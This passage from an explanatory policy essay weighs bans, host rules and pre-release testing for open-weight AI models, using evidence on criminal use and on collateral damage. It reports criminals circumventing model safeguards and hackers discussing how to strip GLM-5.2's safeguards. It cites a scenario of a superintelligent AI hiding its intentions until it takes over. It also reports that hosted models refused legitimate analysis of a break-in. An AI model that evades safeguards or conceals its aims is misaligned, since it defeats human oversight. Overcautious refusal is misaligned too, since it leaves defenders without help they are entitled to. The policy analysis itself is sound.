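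A rule can affect criminals who don't intend to obey it, as long as the companies they depend on do. MacCarthy bases his reply on this. He expects a ban to drive a dangerous model underground rather than eliminate it, and he thinks most people would then find it about as attractive as stolen credit cards or illegal drugs. Offenders would also have more trouble getting and running it, because American model hosts and cloud companies would have to refuse them. Even Stout, who wants the government to abandon export controls, thinks the firms providing access to models are often best placed to act.

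MacCarthy points out that opponents of gun control have long made the same objection. Governments have banned guns anyway, which he thinks has greatly benefited public safety. They also outlaw copyright infringement and images of child abuse, although some people still break those laws.

The comparison with guns is more useful for showing the flaw in the objection than for predicting what a ban would achieve, because someone has to manufacture each illegal gun, while one copy of a model can supply everyone. Images of child abuse are a closer match because they are also files. But strict enforcement against them meets little resistance because hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to want them, whereas thousands of businesses have legitimate reasons to want a capable model.

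MacCarthy concedes that American law cannot easily reach hosts, cloud companies and customers abroad, so he proposes cooperating with China. The two governments already work together against child abuse networks and online scam centres, and he thinks a narrow technical agreement on dangerous models could last despite their other disputes. He would also require every model, foreign or American, to meet American safety rules before entering the American market, to give the United States something to bargain with.

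Until China agrees, this concession takes away much of his reply, because a criminal abroad could still get a banned model from ModelScope.

### What criminals do with AI

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, looked for evidence on whether small obstacles matter to criminals. They searched an archive of more than 100 million posts from forums where cybercriminals trade tools and advice, and found 97,895 AI-related threads started between November 2022 and December 2025. They analysed about 3,200 of these closely, and later added a sample that ran to July 2026.

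Most forum members who used AI used ordinary hosted products such as ChatGPT and Claude, mainly for routine programming and mass-produced text. There was much excitement about models sold without safeguards, but little sign that anyone had found them useful. From late 2024, members complained that tricks for bypassing hosted models' safeguards had become hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Some turned to open-weight models, on which an old trick keeps working because the developer can't update a downloaded copy. But these models were generally worse and slower, and took a lot of computing power to run.

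These findings count against the first premise. People who were willing to break the law still responded to inconvenience, and Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards limit large-scale misuse even when individuals can get round them. A government could check whether a rule on model hosts was working by tracking the price of fake nude pictures, which should rise if the rule makes them harder to produce. In 2023 one forum member was selling them for $1 each, or 90 for $75.

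The same findings also support the case against a ban, because removing open-weight models would prevent little crime if criminals mostly prefer hosted ones. That preference may be changing, since open-weight models have improved a great deal. The R Street Institute reports that within weeks of GLM-5.2's release, hackers on Russian-language platforms were discussing how to remove its safeguards.

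The study covers forums that anyone can join, so it provides little evidence about organised gangs or intelligence services. Hughes and colleagues say that safeguards cannot deter motivated attackers. Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reported that hacking groups affiliated with the Chinese state had more than doubled their attacks since they began handing routine work to AI. An American order to Hugging Face would not affect these groups, so the selectivity objection is correct when the aim is to stop a foreign state's hackers.

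### Rules that miss criminals and rules that don't

Amodei accepts the selectivity objection to one rule and supports another that largely avoids it. In the statement Anthropic published in July, he rejects a ban on American businesses using Chinese open-weight models because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He adds that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, which he says has never been his goal. He instead wants mandatory testing before release. If a test leads a developer to remove a dangerous ability, criminals who later download the model won't get that ability.

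Amodei and MacCarthy both want testing, and both oppose a general ban on open models, which Amodei calls useless and MacCarthy considers "a terrible idea". The ban MacCarthy defends is a different rule that would cover only models that fail the tests.

Amodei does not say what should happen to an open-weight model that fails a test. Astral Codex Ten noted this gap in August. Amodei had praised open-weight models without dangerous capabilities, but the industry expected open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. MacCarthy's position is more complete. If a developer can publish a model that failed a test, the test may warn defenders, but it does not stop anyone from getting the model.

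| Rule | Who has to obey it | Criminals it could affect | Honest people who pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| American businesses may not use Chinese open-weight models | American businesses | Hardly any | Those businesses and their customers |
| American hosts and cloud companies may not handle a model that failed its tests | Hosts and cloud companies | Those who depend on these companies and don't look abroad | Lawful users of that model |
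| Developers must pass tests before they publish | Developers the government has power over | Anyone who would have used a model that the tests blocked or weakened | Developers, and users who wait longer or get a weaker model |

Moonshot's latest release gives some idea of what action before publication can do. Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, reports that K3.1 Pro scored 90.5% on Moonshot's internal hacking test without the company's precautions and 81.0% in the version it released. Everybody who downloads the model, including criminals in countries that ignore American law, gets the weaker version. But the reduction was modest, and K3.1 Pro still beat its predecessor. The reduction also affects security staff who use the model to defend their networks.

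Techdirt (2026) criticises Amodei for also wanting a crackdown on distillation. It argues that tests would find a dangerous ability however the model had acquired it, so the crackdown would only hurt cheaper competitors without improving safety. This is a good argument if the aim is to stop criminals. But Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than America's and use them for war or repression. Testing models before publication would not affect a model that an army keeps for itself, whereas less distillation might leave that army with a weaker model.

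Techdirt also argues that legally required testing can become expensive box-ticking that only the largest companies can afford, and this criticism is harder to answer. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics including David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, call this regulatory capture, meaning that rules written for safety end up protecting established companies. The proposals Amodei cites would exempt less capable models, which would spare most startups and universities but not a small company that built a very capable model.

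### What honest users would lose

The industry letter of July 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), is mostly about the benefits that restrictions would put at risk. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 companies among the signatories, including OpenAI, which signed late. They argue that startups, universities and public institutions can build on open weights without training a model themselves or paying top prices for every task. They add that competition then spreads from models to chips and cloud services, and that a company can keep its data on its own machines without fearing that a single supplier will raise prices or change the product.

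Many of the signatories have money at stake because they sell chips, cloud computing or products built on open-weight models, but the burdens they describe are real. In the letter, they also concede that modified versions of a model are "difficult to trace or reverse" after release. They oppose a prohibition on open weights and "premature restrictions", but don't say what should happen to an individual model that proves dangerous. Their argument is therefore much stronger against a ban on all open-weight models, or all Chinese ones, than against blocking one model that failed a test. If only that model were blocked, the startup and the university could still choose from many others.

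Some users would lose more than money if weights were restricted. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) points out that an electric car or a search-and-rescue drone cannot wait for a distant data centre to respond, and must keep working when the connection fails. The Atlantic Council notes that American scientists regularly use open models. In 2024, NTIA listed reduced transparency among the drawbacks of restricting weights, but it also listed possible benefits, such as making biological weapons harder to develop.

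The most concrete example of safeguards hindering legitimate work comes from defence against hackers. Hugging Face staff investigating the July break-in first tried Claude Opus and Claude Fable. Brookings quotes the company as saying that both models refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analysing an attack the same as launching one. The staff then turned to GLM-5.2, which helped them work out how the intruders had got in. Vetted defenders can use Mythos, which has fewer restrictions, but a company may not have arranged access before it is attacked.

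One investigation cannot settle whether open weights help defenders more than attackers overall, as the letter's signatories expect and Amodei doubts.

R Street also warns about depending on a few closed providers. It argues that after the 18-day shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, developers in Jakarta or Nairobi won't commit to a technology that officials in Washington can switch off, and will use what is available, which is increasingly Chinese. If China restricts its releases too, American open-weight models could become the only ones that neither government controls. Supporters of restrictions have no easy answer, because any rule that pushes people towards hosted models also gives governments and a few companies more power over them.

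### Mistakes and private decisions

Restrictions can also affect people they were not meant for. Italy's Piracy Shield, a system for stopping illegal football streams, is a well-documented example. In *90th Minute*, Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues reconstructed what the system had blocked. Copyright holders report an address to the national regulator, which orders internet providers to block it within 30 minutes. Many unrelated websites can share one numerical address, so blocking a stream's address can also block the other websites that use it.

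In slides for the IETF, which sets technical standards for the internet, the researchers reported 7,114 domain names that the system had blocked as collateral damage. Of the 1,127 websites they classified by hand, 510 had nothing to do with streaming. Techdirt's *Italy’s Piracy Shield Is Just As Big A Disaster As Everyone Predicted* mentions a car mechanic, an accountant and a nunnery among those affected. The system also disrupted Google Drive, according to APNIC's *An Italian case study* (2025). Piracy Monitor's *Italy* reports that some streamers evaded the blocks by moving to new addresses. In those cases the selectivity objection was right, since unrelated websites remained blocked after the pirates had moved.

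A model host with 30 minutes to act on each complaint would probably make similar mistakes, particularly if it relied on automatic tests for derivative models. But a host rarely needs to act so fast, because people may use a model for months, whereas a football match is over in two hours. The host would usually have time to compare weights and hear from the uploader before removing anything, except just after an unexpected release, when copies are spreading quickly.

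Procedural safeguards in a law do not help when a private company imposes a restriction on its own. Card companies' contracts led Civitai to remove every model of a real person, including harmless ones. To get the same result, a legislature would have had to define what it was banning, and people could have challenged the law in court. Card companies do not have to offer either protection. Boyle feared that governments would use private firms to avoid constitutional limits, but firms can also impose restrictions that no government asked for.

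### Whether to wait for the first disaster

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, doubts that open-weight models can remain unrestricted for long, but he would not try to restrict them now. His main reason is that he expects the first serious incident to bring restrictions without much campaigning, whereas fighting for them earlier would use up goodwill against a strong coalition and probably fail. He also thinks open weights are worth a try because they are the only way for people to own an AI instead of using one on a company's terms, and because their supporters might be right that defenders can cope.

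Alexander makes an exception for the risk that a superintelligent AI seizes power. Such an AI would hide its intentions until it was ready, so there might be no small incident to serve as a warning. But he thinks open-weight models add only a limited amount to this risk, because the best closed models are about six months ahead and could help people prepare. In the joint British and American study of hacking ability, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. danielms (2026), who works for a company that serves open-weight models, goes further in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, arguing that the urgent task is to stop the leading laboratories, whose internal models are far ahead and probably pulling away.

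If governments wait until the first disaster to impose a ban, the ban can't recall copies of the model that caused it. Alexander's plan therefore depends on a weaker model causing a smaller incident first, early enough for governments to stop the stronger one.

A simple calculation shows when that is likely. Suppose that attacks of a certain kind happen at random, at an average rate of *r* a year. Let *t* be the time in years between the release of a model that makes these attacks slightly worse and the release of one that makes them catastrophic. The chance of at least one attack in between is

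1 − e^(−rt)

If attacks occur once every two years on average and the gap is six months, the chance of a warning is only about 22%. Alexander expects AI to make biological attacks more frequent as well as more deadly. If attacks became eight times as frequent, the chance would rise to about 86%, though governments would still need some of the six months to act.

For hacking, *r* is so large that a warning is almost certain, and Alexander thinks damage from hacking alone would be enough to alarm governments. If they responded by restricting all capable open-weight models, they might stop one that was dangerous in biology before any biological attack happened. But their response would not help if developers had already published that model, or if it covered only hacking.

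### Disagreements that evidence could settle

Much of this dispute is about facts that people could investigate. Forum posts and prices can help show how much a restriction hinders criminals. Records of break-ins would help establish whether attackers or defenders gain more from open weights. A host can count the models it removes by mistake. How much warning there would be before a biological disaster is also a question of fact, but it is much harder to estimate.

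Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Axios points out that Amodei and supporters of open weights agree that nobody can revoke access to a released model. Amodei considers this a danger, while supporters value it because no single company can control who uses the model. People also disagree about who should bear unavoidable harm. Women in sexual deepfakes are harmed if hosts allow models of real people, but hobbyists who made innocent portraits lose their work if hosts remove all such models.

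Suppose everyone agreed that blocking a model would cost honest users $1 billion a year and reduce the annual chance of an attack that kills a million people from two in 10,000 to one in 10,000. The rule would save 100 lives a year on average, at $10 million each, which is close to what American regulators are willing to spend per life on safety rules. People who accept all these numbers could still disagree about the rule. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is worse than the same number of deaths spread over many years would probably block the model, while someone who thinks a government needs strong proof before it takes a useful tool away from innocent people might refuse.
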